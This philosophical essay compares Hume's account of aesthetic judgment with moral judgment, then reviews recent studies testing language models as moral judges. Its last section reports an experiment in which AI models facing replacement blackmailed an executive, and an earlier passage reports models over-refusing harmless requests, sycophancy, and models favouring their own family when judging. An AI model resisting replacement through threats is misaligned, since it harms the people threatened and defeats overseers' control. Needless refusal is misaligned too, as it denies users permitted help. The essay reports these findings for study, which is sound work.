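The best support for carrying the model over to morals is in Hume's *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He says that some natural beauty pleases us at first sight, and that if it doesn't, no reasoning will help. The fine arts often require a good deal of reasoning "in order to feel the proper sentiment", and he thinks moral beauty is mostly like them (EPM 1.9). If so, a judge of character needs to make comparisons and use good sense, as a critic does.

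In the first appendix, Hume again compares the two kinds of beauty. Architects can describe every part of a pillar, but its elegance appears only when someone capable of feeling it looks at the whole (EPM App1.15). Cicero can describe the crimes of Verres, a Roman governor who plundered Sicily, but a listener who felt no indignation or compassion could not learn from the description where the villainy lay (EPM App1.16). Hume concludes that taste "gives the sentiment of beauty and deformity, vice and virtue" (EPM App1.21).

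This shows that we judge art and character with the same faculty, but not that we need the same experts for both. People hear symphonies and fire alarms with the same ears, and nobody needs training to recognise an alarm.

Commentators disagree about how closely the moral judge resembles the critic. Sayre-McCord holds that the general point of view "parallels to an extraordinary degree" that of a qualified critic. Mason's *Moral Prejudice and Aesthetic Deformity* (2001) quotes this claim and disputes it. Ben-Moshe thinks Hume's pairings justify the idea of qualified moral judges, though his own version opens the role to almost anyone. Chamberlain names Don Garrett and Sayre-McCord as defenders of a close analogy and rejects it. He agrees that moral and aesthetic feelings arise in similar ways, but if approval is as automatic as he thinks, a critic's skill can add little to it. He grants that,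 for Hume, "uncultivated nations" prize courage above justice because they have not yet fully experienced the benefits of justice (EPM 7.15), so even on his account experience can improve moral feeling.

### Rough heroes

In the essay on taste, Hume expects critics to accept innocent old customs and overlook pagan theology, but he treats morals differently. When a poet describes vicious manners without marking them as blameable, Hume calls this "a real deformity" in the poem (ST 32). He may excuse the poet because of the age the poet lived in, but he still can't enjoy the work.

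He applies this to modern France as well as ancient Greece. Hume thinks religious errors do a poem no harm "while they remain merely principles" (ST 34), but that bigotry has disfigured two fine tragedies, Corneille's *Polyeucte* and Racine's *Athalie* (ST 35). In *Athalie*, the high priest Joad finds his wife talking to a priest of Baal and asks if she isn't afraid that the earth will open and flames devour them both. Hume says Parisian audiences applaud such speeches, while a London audience would be just as pleased to hear Achilles call Agamemnon a dog.

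This seems to conflict with ST 21, which tells a critic to place himself in the position of the intended audience. Homer's audience admired Achilles. Mason calls the problem the "moral prejudice dilemma". A critic must either set aside his moral convictions, which perverts his sentiments, or keep them and look prejudiced. She answers that Hume sorts prejudices into innocent ones, which a critic should adopt for the occasion, and vicious ones, which he should refuse. A critic has only his own feelings to judge with, so it makes no sense to require him to corrupt them.

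Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's ‘Of the Standard of Taste’*, asks why we shouldn't conclude instead that only ancient Greeks are fit to judge the *Iliad*. His solution relies on good sense. It is rash to dismiss a play because its kings cook their own dinner, since no standard condemns cooking. But a standard does condemn cruelty, and a reader with good sense applies it when he refuses to admire cruelty in a work.

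This probably clears Hume of contradiction, but it means the critic judges the play by a moral standard he already holds. So does a devout Parisian who applauds Joad. To show which of them is right, Hume would have to look beyond the essay on taste and consider what religious hatred does to people.

Moral sentiment is also less rigid than the essay suggests. Hume says that people changed their minds about almsgiving and luxury when they learned more about the effects. *Universal Moral Standards and the Problem of Cultural Relativism* (2013) finds four kinds of moral disagreement in "A Dialogue". One side may be wrong, moral principles may be too imprecise to exclude either view, the dispute may concern a morally indifferent matter of taste, or "artificial" moral sentiments may have caused it. The paper argues that none of these supports relativism, but imprecise principles leave room for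 reasonable people to differ.

Mason points out that in "A Dialogue" Hume excuses the Greeks' rough valour because it was useful to a society at war. A spectator may therefore approve of a real Greek warrior even though a reader should not admire a similar one in Homer. The two verdicts are compatible if the spectator considers what valour did for the Greeks, while Homer asks the reader to share their admiration for it.

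### Why readers resist

Hume gives two reasons for refusing to share Homer's attitudes: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should" (ST 32). Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about which matters more. Readers will accept in a story that a man has turned into an insect. But Kendall Walton (1994) imagined a story which states that a woman did right to kill her baby because it was a girl, and most readers won't accept that even as part of the story. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance.

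Richard Moran (1994) and Tamar Szabó Gendler (2000) drew heavily on Hume's paragraphs. Gendler argues that readers mostly could imagine a fiction's objectionable moral attitudes but are unwilling to, because they suspect the author of recommending those attitudes for real life. She thinks Hume feared that a reader who overcame his normal feelings about a fictional crime might find it easier to do so with a real one. Moran finds a tension in Hume, who seems to treat moral convictions as fragile but also describes a critic who is confident of them.

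Winegar replies that Hume didn't think our sentiments fragile. In his essay "The Sceptic", Hume says that only constant effort and habit change a person's sentiments, so reading Homer for an afternoon would do no harm. On Winegar's reading, a man who trusts his moral standard sees no reason to use a false one, even for a moment.

Mason doubts that "cannot" is true of most people. She suspects that many of us can enjoy imagining what we think wicked, since "the basest fantasies" consist of little else. If she is right, resistance is partly an achievement, and the imaginative flexibility that makes someone a good critic could make him a poor judge of a charming tyrant.

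Freedom from prejudice must therefore mean something narrower in morals than in art. A moral judge should set aside his own interest and learn the circumstances of the people he judges, but he need not approve of what they approve of. This changes one of the five marks of Hume's good critic, but the account can still be applied to moral judges.

### Whose pleasure counts

On Mason's reading, a critic has to enjoy the work himself. By contrast, she can judge that a brand of liver treats for her dog is excellent, even though their look and smell repel her, because she can imagine the dog's joy. Hume's moral spectator judges people in roughly the same way, since he is pleased by the pleasure that a trait gives to someone else. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we do not come to approve of a poem by sympathy with the large numbers of other people it pleases.

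This difference weakens the analogy most. If every qualified critic, rested and attentive, finds an ode dull, Hume has no ground left for calling it good. But suppose five people with all his marks of a good judge admire the planter who treats his slaves harshly, because they have thought only about his friends. The slaves belong to his circle too, and they are in pain whether or not the judges think of them, so the judges' agreement cannot make up for leaving them out.

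Hume's five marks don't require a judge to care about anyone, which weakens the defence that such judges were not really qualified. A skilled bully has delicacy, because he notices the faintest embarrassment. He has had years of practice, and he may choose his victims without prejudice. He lacks humanity, which Hume assumes everyone has to some degree.

So the judges' joint verdict can't be the standard of virtue in the way that Hume says it is the standard of beauty. It can be good evidence about a person's character, provided that the judges have sympathised with the people he affects. The judges have no special authority even if Hume defines virtue by a spectator's approbation, so that pain would not count if no spectator ever minded it. That definition makes morals depend on feelings that people in general have.

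### Few judges or everyone

Hume thinks few people are qualified to judge a poem, whereas anyone can take up the general point of view with some effort. At EPM 1.10 he adds that people's "quick sensibility" about merit is so universal that a philosopher can hardly go wrong in listing the virtues. The philosopher has an easier task than a critic ranking epic poets, because he needs only to ask whether he would want people to ascribe a quality to him, and whether a friend or an enemy would be likely to do so.

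But this method produces only a list of names, and people who agree on the names can still disagree about particular cases, such as whether a host gives lavish dinners out of kindness or to show off. Some people are much better at judging such cases than others, so judging morals is more like judging art than it seems.

The difference still matters, because nobody can opt out of morals. A man with no ear for verse can leave poetry alone, but he has to deal with his children and neighbours. We blame him if he treats them badly, which would be unfair if only a few experts could see what was wrong. Rare judges may help other people see moral faults, but people must also be able to see some of them on their own.

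### Harm and interest

Hume says at the start of Book 3 of the *Treatise* that we fancy "the peace of society to be at stake" in every decision about morals (T 3.1.1.1). People rarely feel this when they judge poems. An innocent person can lose her job and friends over a false accusation, which is a greater harm than the loss of some readers that an author may suffer after a bad review.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, and 20 of the 100 people who come before him are guilty. He will blame 18 of the guilty and 8 of the innocent, so nearly a third of the people he blames will be innocent. An equally accurate editor who printed 18 good poems and 8 bad ones would have a respectable magazine. If the judge blamed people only when two equally good colleagues agreed with him, and their errors were independent, he would blame about 15 of the guilty, let the other 5 off, and almost never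 blame an innocent person. Hume's judges can still serve in morals, but they need a higher standard of proof for blame than for praise. They should also let the accused explain herself, which a poem cannot do.

Moral judges also have more at stake than critics do. If a critic is the author's rival, somebody else can review the book. Hume's example of a corrupted judge is Nero, who had his mother killed. Nero knew all the facts, but flattery and "a long perseverance in the most enormous crimes" had hardened him against the feelings that make other people condemn him (EPM App1.12).

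When a judge has a stake in a moral question, we can usually ask someone who doesn't. But sometimes every possible judge belongs to one side, as when people ask how they may treat animals or how much debt they may leave to people not yet born. Even a well-qualified human panel would have a stake in these questions, so its unanimous agreement would be weak evidence. In such cases, Hume's appeal to qualified judges of art doesn't carry over to morals.

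### Taking a moral verdict on trust

A driver who knows nothing about steel can sensibly adopt an engineer's opinion that a bridge is unsafe. In matters of taste, by contrast, someone who hasn't seen a film can say he hears that it is beautiful, but "It's beautiful" would sound odd coming from him, however good his source. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that for Hume we do not infer beauty. Even if we know that a sonnet has the same form as a beautiful one, somebody has to read it to find out whether it is as good.

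Moral verdicts seem more like judgments of a film than judgments of a bridge. If a man says that eating meat is wrong, and his only reason is that a wise friend told him so, we feel uneasy even if the friend is right. The analogy with art holds here, and it counts against deferring to moral experts as we defer to engineers.

Hume's view that reason alone cannot move us helps to explain the unease. Suppose a man accepts on authority that it is cruel to tease a shy colleague. He has learned how good judges feel about teasing and may stop, but a week later he may mimic her accent because he never felt what was wrong. Alison Hills (2009) makes a related point without relying on Hume. She argues that people should aim for moral understanding, which includes grasping why an act is wrong and being able to judge similar cases, and that trusting someone else's verdict does not give them that understanding.

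The art critics Hume describes don't need that kind of trust. He says that many people who have only a faint perception of beauty when left to themselves can still relish "any fine stroke, which is pointed out to them" (ST 27). Similarly, a good moral judge can tell the man that his colleague has eaten lunch alone in her car since the teasing began. He can take that fact on trust, and may then come to disapprove of the teasing through his own sympathy.

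Moral decisions often can't wait for this, however. A filmgoer can postpone his opinion until he has seen the film, but a nurse whose patient's family want her to lie to the patient may have to answer his questions this afternoon. David Enoch (2014) argues that someone who knows that a friend judges such cases better should follow the friend, because this lowers the risk of wronging somebody. This is a good argument about how to act, but it has much less force in art, where a reader who trusts his own bad taste wrongs nobody. The friend's verdict also won't help the nurse with the next patient unless she learns what the friend noticed.

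## Testing an artificial moral judge against Hume's criteria

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor, a machine that people could consult about moral decisions. They modelled it on Firth's ideal observer, except that it would apply the user's own moral principles, so two people with different values could get different advice. In 2023 Tomczak proposed an artificial impartial spectator, a name that recalls the imagined judge of conduct in Adam Smith's moral theory.

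The obvious candidates today are language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting the next word. Arguably, they already come closer to Hume's true critics than any person does. They have practised on more books than anyone could read in a lifetime, they can compare works from every age and nation, and they have no friends or enemies among the authors. But they learned from bad critics as well as good ones, and their training text almost certainly includes Hume's remark about the parrot, so they can still pick up other people's prejudices.

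Each test of Hume's criteria needs two changes to a case, one that should leave the verdict the same and one that should alter it. If the tester made only the first change, a judge who gave every act the same verdict would pass, since nationality, luck and gender would never sway him.

| Criterion | Should leave the verdict alone | Should alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The victim's nationality | The number of victims |
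| Luck | Whether the unattended child drowned | How long his mother left him |
| Delicacy | A sad story about something else | One word that makes a prisoner guilty |
| Good sense | How official a rule sounds | Whether the rule is unjust |
| Prejudice | The wrongdoer's gender | What the wrongdoer did |

Most published tests are simpler than a test against Hume's criteria would be. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

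### Distance

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, examined how models trade lives in one country against lives in another. They offered forced choices between outcomes and fitted a curve to the answers for each country X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here U is the value the model seems to place on N lives in that country, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each country. Suppose that a is 1 for two countries, and that b is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. One life in the second country then has a value of 0.7, the same as about 2 lives in the first, because ln(2) is about 0.7. By this method GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

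The format of the question may have produced much of this ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell 2025), GPT-4o valued lives equally in every country when it had a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a ranking of countries appeared when the midpoint was removed. A model that cannot call two outcomes equal has to choose one, and if it regularly chooses the same way, the choice looks like a preference. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), when 24 models could answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. But a neutral answer does not show how a model would allocate a scarce vaccine, when some people have to get it before others.

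Verdicts also change with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (*LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026) gave five models the same choices as plain questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes, including lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size could take a model from valuing lives in two regions equally in an essay to valuing one region's lives about two and a half times as much in a news article. These models seem to judge from a different position for each kind of writing, whereas Hume wanted spectators to return to one steady position.

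*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports the pay that five models accepted as compensation for people's time in 193 countries. All five put Europe highest and Africa lowest. Such differences are not always a fault, because they may reflect actual wages, which are lower in Malawi than in Norway. The effect of wording is harder to justify. Mistral Large 3 gave the continents averages between $9 and $18 under two phrasings of the question, but under a third it gave every country $25, the maximum.

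Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether closeness to the people at risk affects moral judgment. They took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages, and replaced the strangers at risk with the decision-maker's family. Other versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described the suffering vividly. Most shifts across 22 models were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. On average the family version moved the models least, but it had the largest effect, 12 points, among 132 people who answered a sample of 20 dilemmas.

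The models' smaller shift is not clearly better or worse by Hume's standard, since he thought people rightly blame a man who puts a stranger before his family. The dilemmas also ask what someone close to the victims should do, whereas the general point of view governs how a spectator judges that person. The person closest to a chatbot is probably its user, and researchers have found that models tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy. So a better test of distance would have each person in a quarrel tell the model the same facts in the first person, and check whether the model sides with whoever is speaking.

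### Luck

People are easy to outperform here. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the case of the heart patient. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. But the physician whose patient died had made the safer choice, since the operation had a 2% death rate in his case, compared with 8% in the other. A model that judged by the odds would rate his decision higher.

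In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured whether chance affects what models learn from a decision. In each of 256 invented workplaces, a model had a choice of two tools. One had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. The model read about an earlier run, whose outcome Nakayashiki had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then saw the full record and the lesson, and chose a tool.

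When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The lesson added no evidence to the record, so the models were in much the same position as Baron and Hershey's students, who knew the odds and still rated the physician lower for a bad outcome. Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect. The effect was below 10 percentage points for the three Claude and two GPT models. It was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent accidents, which suggests that some models reasonably suspected a fault in the tool when the record didn't say so.

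Choosing a tool differs from blaming a person, but Nakayashiki mentions a result closer to blame. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in models than in people. A direct test of moral luck could use Kneer and Machery's two mothers, Anna and Beth. It would have to describe them in separate sessions, because a model that reads both stories at once may rate the mothers alike only to keep its answers consistent.

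### Delicacy

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov, Seth Lazar and colleagues gave people and models twelve written cases and asked for the relevant facts, the reasons those facts supported, an argument and a conclusion. Judges who did not know which answers came from models rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. When the researchers added a lot of irrelevant detail to the cases, the models' ratings fell relative to people's.

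In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a larger successor. His group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000, covering a range of moral concerns and areas of life, from the family to public affairs. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then with a distraction, such as irrelevant detail or the transcript of an unrelated chat. Their lists hardly changed. Lazar says this kind of delicacy "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may be too easy. It can detect some failures, since the distractions completely threw off a very small model.

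Another study seems to contradict this result, but the two are compatible because the first measured what the models noticed and the second measured what they concluded. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added emotional pictures and stories that had no bearing on the case, and the models' verdicts shifted by more than 30% even in clear cases. Similarly, Sancho's kinsman could taste the leather in every glass and still rate the wine higher when cheerful music was playing. Hume's judge has to notice the right things and also respond to them in proportion.

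Emotional wording has a similar effect. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took everyday acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, and described the speaker as "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse" while doing them. Most of the seven models rated the acts higher when the emotion was positive and lower when it was negative, by up to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. In a second set of cases, the added emotion reversed the models' ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim up to 20% of the time. Larger models were less affected, and human raters did not show this pattern.

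Saim and Jiang found that remorse made models more lenient, which is odd for a negative emotion but may be good judgment. For Hume, an act matters as a sign of character, and a person who regrets cutting off his daughter's internet access shows something about his character that a person who does it proudly does not. A tester who counts every effect of emotion as an error would penalise a judge for noticing this difference.

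Models can also miss moral distinctions that people make. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people judged campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two alike. The study tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but its design is good because changing a single word changes people's moral judgment.

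All these tests share a weakness that Snoswell and colleagues call moral packaging: someone has already reduced the situation to a paragraph and removed nearly all the irrelevant detail. Only one of the 69 papers they surveyed required models to find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. The guest who noticed how often the poor friend said thank you had to pick that out of a whole evening's talk. Lazar's group has begun to test this ability with 190 first-person video clips full of irrelevant detail, but it has no human scores to compare with the models'.

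### Reasoning and good sense

MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, tests a model's reasoning rather than its verdicts. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer considers a particular person's interests. The model being tested analyses the dilemma, and a second model checks its answer against the list. The best models met about 60% to 70% of the criteria.

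Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. A philosopher writing a list tries to include everything, while a model giving advice leaves things out. They therefore asked models to write lists too. On 100 dilemmas, the lists of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote those lists, the models' original scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

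This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that the best models are good judges, because much smaller models did almost as well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to write an analysis, Llama scored 53.5 and Gemini 71.9. Listing considerations therefore seems easy, and weighing them in an argument seems to be a better test of good sense. The coverage score also counts only the philosophers' considerations that a model listed, so it doesn't penalize irrelevant additions. Considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar think these additions are relevant. If some are not, the models may have scored well partly by listing everything they could think of.

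Hume also wanted a critic to ask whether a work achieves its purpose, and a judge with good sense would ask the same about a rule. *Blind Refusal*, a 2026 paper by Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar, tests whether models do this. Users asked models to help them get round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when doing so would harm nobody. The test also included requests that a model ought to refuse. According to Lazar, OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule, while Grok helped with nearly everything, including many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of request, though they also refused too often. Like the man who reports leather in every glass, a model that refuses 90% of bad requests and 90% of harmless ones has a d' of zero, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

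A judge's verdicts should also be consistent with one another. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome that improve step by step. They compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers the fourth rung to some alternative 50% of the time, it should prefer the fifth at least as often. They counted a model's preferences between a ladder and an alternative as coherent only if the rate at which it chose the ladder's outcome never fell from one rung to the next.

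| Model | Coherent curves, answering at once | Coherent curves, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the largest model was not the most coherent. The test is strict, because a single small dip makes the whole curve fail. If each of the six steps up a ladder held independently 95% of the time, 0.95⁶ or about 74% of curves would pass, which is what the best of these models achieved. On the same assumption, the 41.3% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning corresponds to steps that hold about 86% of the time. These models are therefore less erratic than the table suggests, but reversing at one step in seven is still too often for a good judge.

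### Prejudice and the wording of questions

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), models from six families judged the fairness of 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronoun, for a total of 14,850. The changes altered the verdicts significantly. This test is like marking essays with the names removed and has the same limits, but a tester can do it on a scale that no teacher could manage.

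Some biases concern the question rather than the person. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published four experiments on these in 2025. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people recruited from a representative American sample. In dilemmas that set a rule against a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A later experiment found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model may answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague, and also when asked whether to keep quiet about the colleague.

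Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. If they are right, the models acquired these biases from people who were trying to make them cautious, much as Hume's acquaintances absorbed the prejudices of one government. Newer models may not have the same biases, but a tester can easily check by phrasing each question both ways and discarding any verdict that changes.

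### Panels of models

Hume's standard is a joint verdict. A panel of models is easy to assemble, but its value depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. If errors correlate at 0.5, a hundred models count as fewer than two independent judges.

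Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a small model that chose correctly between two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The extra votes added only 1.9 percentage points, though this model is a poor test of juries because a majority vote can't make a usually wrong judge reliable. A much stronger model, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

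The verdict can also depend on which models are on the panel. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues 2026), four families of models judged one another's writing in 9,312 comparisons. Every family favoured its own members, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of the outcomes reached by a balanced panel. Hume's critic was supposed to forget that he was the author's friend. The study tested judgments of writing quality, but the same bias would matter if models came to judge the conduct of other models.

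On moral questions, models may disagree more than these results suggest. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral concerns from one another and from a representative sample of Americans, and that the differences grew as the models became more capable. Models might therefore share factual mistakes and still weigh loyalty or fairness differently. A split panel could reflect either a blameless difference or the way two companies trained their models, and a unanimous one could mean only that every verdict rested on the same false report. Adding people who know the case would do more to make the joint verdict trustworthy than adding a tenth model.

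### Must the judge feel?

On the belief reading of Hume, a model that passed all these tests would have everything it needs to make moral judgments, because it could accurately predict what people would feel at close range. It would be like the man blind from birth who has learned that blood is red, except that it would have learned the colour of nearly everything.

Predictions have to be accurate in degree as well as in order. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard's team compared two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The ratings correlated highly but differed clearly in 52 of the situations. The models rated bad acts worse than people did, and good acts better. If people rate three acts 3, 4 and 5 and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect even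 though the model judges the worst act much more harshly.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, make a bolder argument against requiring feeling. They use John Rawls's account of a person, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life, and argue that a system could have both without being sentient (having experiences that feel good or bad). They do not think current systems have either. If they are right, a machine could understand and act on principles of fairness without feeling anything, but that would not give it approbation.

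A machine might fall short at the last stage of sympathy as Hume describes it. A language model can infer from a letter that its writer is afraid, so it plausibly forms an idea of the fear. Hume's spectator needs a lively awareness of himself to turn that idea into a feeling. It is unclear whether a language model has any such awareness, and without it the model would not feel the fear.

The missing stage would matter most in new cases. Nobody knows how people will feel, after years of experience, about a company that sells conversations with a simulation of a dead parent. A person can imagine being the widow or the child and consult his own reaction, while a machine without feelings can only extrapolate from how people have reacted to other things. But people's first reactions to strange cases are often poor, and even professional philosophers' reactions depend on how the cases are worded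 and ordered. A careful extrapolation from what is useful and agreeable to people might do better than most first reactions, though someone would later have to check it against how widows and children actually felt.

Lazar asks whether moral competence without sentience would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. It probably wouldn't, because today's models learned morals from people who have feelings. A machine that reached the same verdicts without encountering human praise or blame would be a much more serious problem for Hume.

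Models may also have something like feelings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported patterns of activity inside one of the company's Claude models that correspond to emotions such as fear and desperation. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's behaviour. They took no position on whether the model experiences anything. A follower of Hume could argue that a state with the right effects is close to a calm passion, since people barely notice calm passions. But Hume treats approbation as a pleasure, and evidence about a state's effects cannot show whether it is pleasant.

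Even if models have feelings, or something like them, that would not qualify them as judges. The employer who prefers his servant to Brutus has plenty of feeling, but it needs correction. Adding the word "joy" changed the verdicts of Saim and Jiang's models, so whatever stands in for feeling in a machine needs correction too.

### Who certifies the judge?

Hume treats the question of who is a good judge as one of fact (ST 24–25), and some of the facts about a machine are unusually easy to find. A tester can ask a model about the same act thousands of times, erasing its memory and changing the name each time, which is impossible with a human critic.

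A model must pass many tests before a clean record is good evidence that it rarely gives bad verdicts. If it gives a bad verdict with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model that passes 1,000 tests without a bad verdict might therefore still give three in every 1,000 conversations, or 3,000 in a million. The calculation assumes that the conversations resemble the tests. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that a certificate should name the task tested, since a model that values lives equally in answer to plain questions may not do so in a news article. Snoswell and colleagues add that newer models may have seen widely available tests during their training.

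Hume's regress arises again when models mark other models. A model marks the answers in MoReBench, and models wrote and checked the ladders in *Incoherent Values?*, though people also reviewed them. If the marker shares the candidate's blind spot, neither will detect it, just as the three spectators failed to detect their prejudice against the Catholic headmistress. People can audit a sample of the marking, but they have blind spots too.

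Lazar's group evaluates a verdict by whether it is well reasoned and falls within the range that people in a pluralistic society can accept, not by whether it matches a list of true verdicts. This leaves room for something like Hume's blameless variation. Lazar sees a difficulty in applying this standard to very powerful systems. A thoroughly selfish libertarian may hold a reasonable view, but most people would not want a superintelligent one. He still would not have such a system enforce one demanding conception of the good, because that should terrify everyone who does not share it. He would prefer the system to justify its actions in terms that the people under its power could not reasonably reject.

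Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by a well-known philosopher. These ratings show how much people are inclined to trust the model, but they don't establish that it is a qualified judge. Lazar points out that length and style often sway such ratings. Hume worried about pretenders, whose advice would sound better than it is.

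### Deferring to the machine or arguing with it

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from an adviser. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she takes his word for it. If he points at the window, she sees the rain herself. They call the first deference and the second inspiration, and argue that moral advisers should inspire.

One reason is that advice improves people morally only if it improves their motives. A man who stops teasing a colleague because his phone told him to has the same motives as before, and without the phone he may start again. Another is that people who rely on a machine may lose their own moral skill, as people who always use satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. Arriving on time may be worth losing a sense of direction, but Landes and colleagues think moral skill is valuable in itself and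 no gain in cooking or driving makes up for losing it.

Inspiration also requires less trust. In another of their examples, Rahij greets Sonja with a running joke that she has messed up the statistics in her paper. She checks and finds that she has. Rahij knew nothing about the error, but Sonja learned of it from his joke because she could verify it herself. A machine without feelings or beliefs could likewise help someone notice a friend's humiliation, and he would then respond with his own sympathy. Landes and colleagues therefore favour "Socratic" advisers, which question users rather than tell them what to do.

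A Socratic adviser deals with the worry about feeling more successfully than the worry about bias, because it still chooses what the user attends to. A machine that always drew attention to the landlord's difficulties and never to the tenant's could lead a user to an unfair verdict through his own sympathy, and he would trust the verdict more because he had reached it himself. A Socratic adviser therefore needs the same tests of distance and prejudice as one that gives verdicts, but applied to the questions it asks.

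It also takes time, and the nurse has to answer her patient this afternoon. She could ask the machine for a verdict and the facts that support it, act on the verdict if she cannot find anything wrong, and argue the case through with a colleague afterwards. That is probably the best use of a machine whose record is good but not perfect, as long as the hospital keeps leaving time for the discussion with the colleague.

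### Judging well and acting badly

Professional ethicists behave no better than other professors. Similarly, Snoswell and colleagues write that models' understanding of morality far exceeds their moral behaviour. They think developers could use a model that judges well to train better behaviour, because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that people and models both held patients who had damaged their own health responsible for their disease, but people were more willing to let this affect who received treatment. On a seven-point scale of how unfair it would be to allocate care by past behaviour, people averaged 3.9 and models 5.6. The models may well be right to refuse, since doctors also learn not to ration care by blame. But anyone who expected the models to act on their judgments as people do would have predicted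 their decisions wrongly.

The gap between a model's moral judgment and its conduct can be dangerous. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models as email assistants in invented companies. Some learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose him, and some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before sending the threat. The researchers designed the situation to leave few other options, and those models are now old. Still, a model that calls blackmail wrong and then commits it would pass a test of moral judgment while failing as a moral agent, as Hume's sensible knave does when he cheats.

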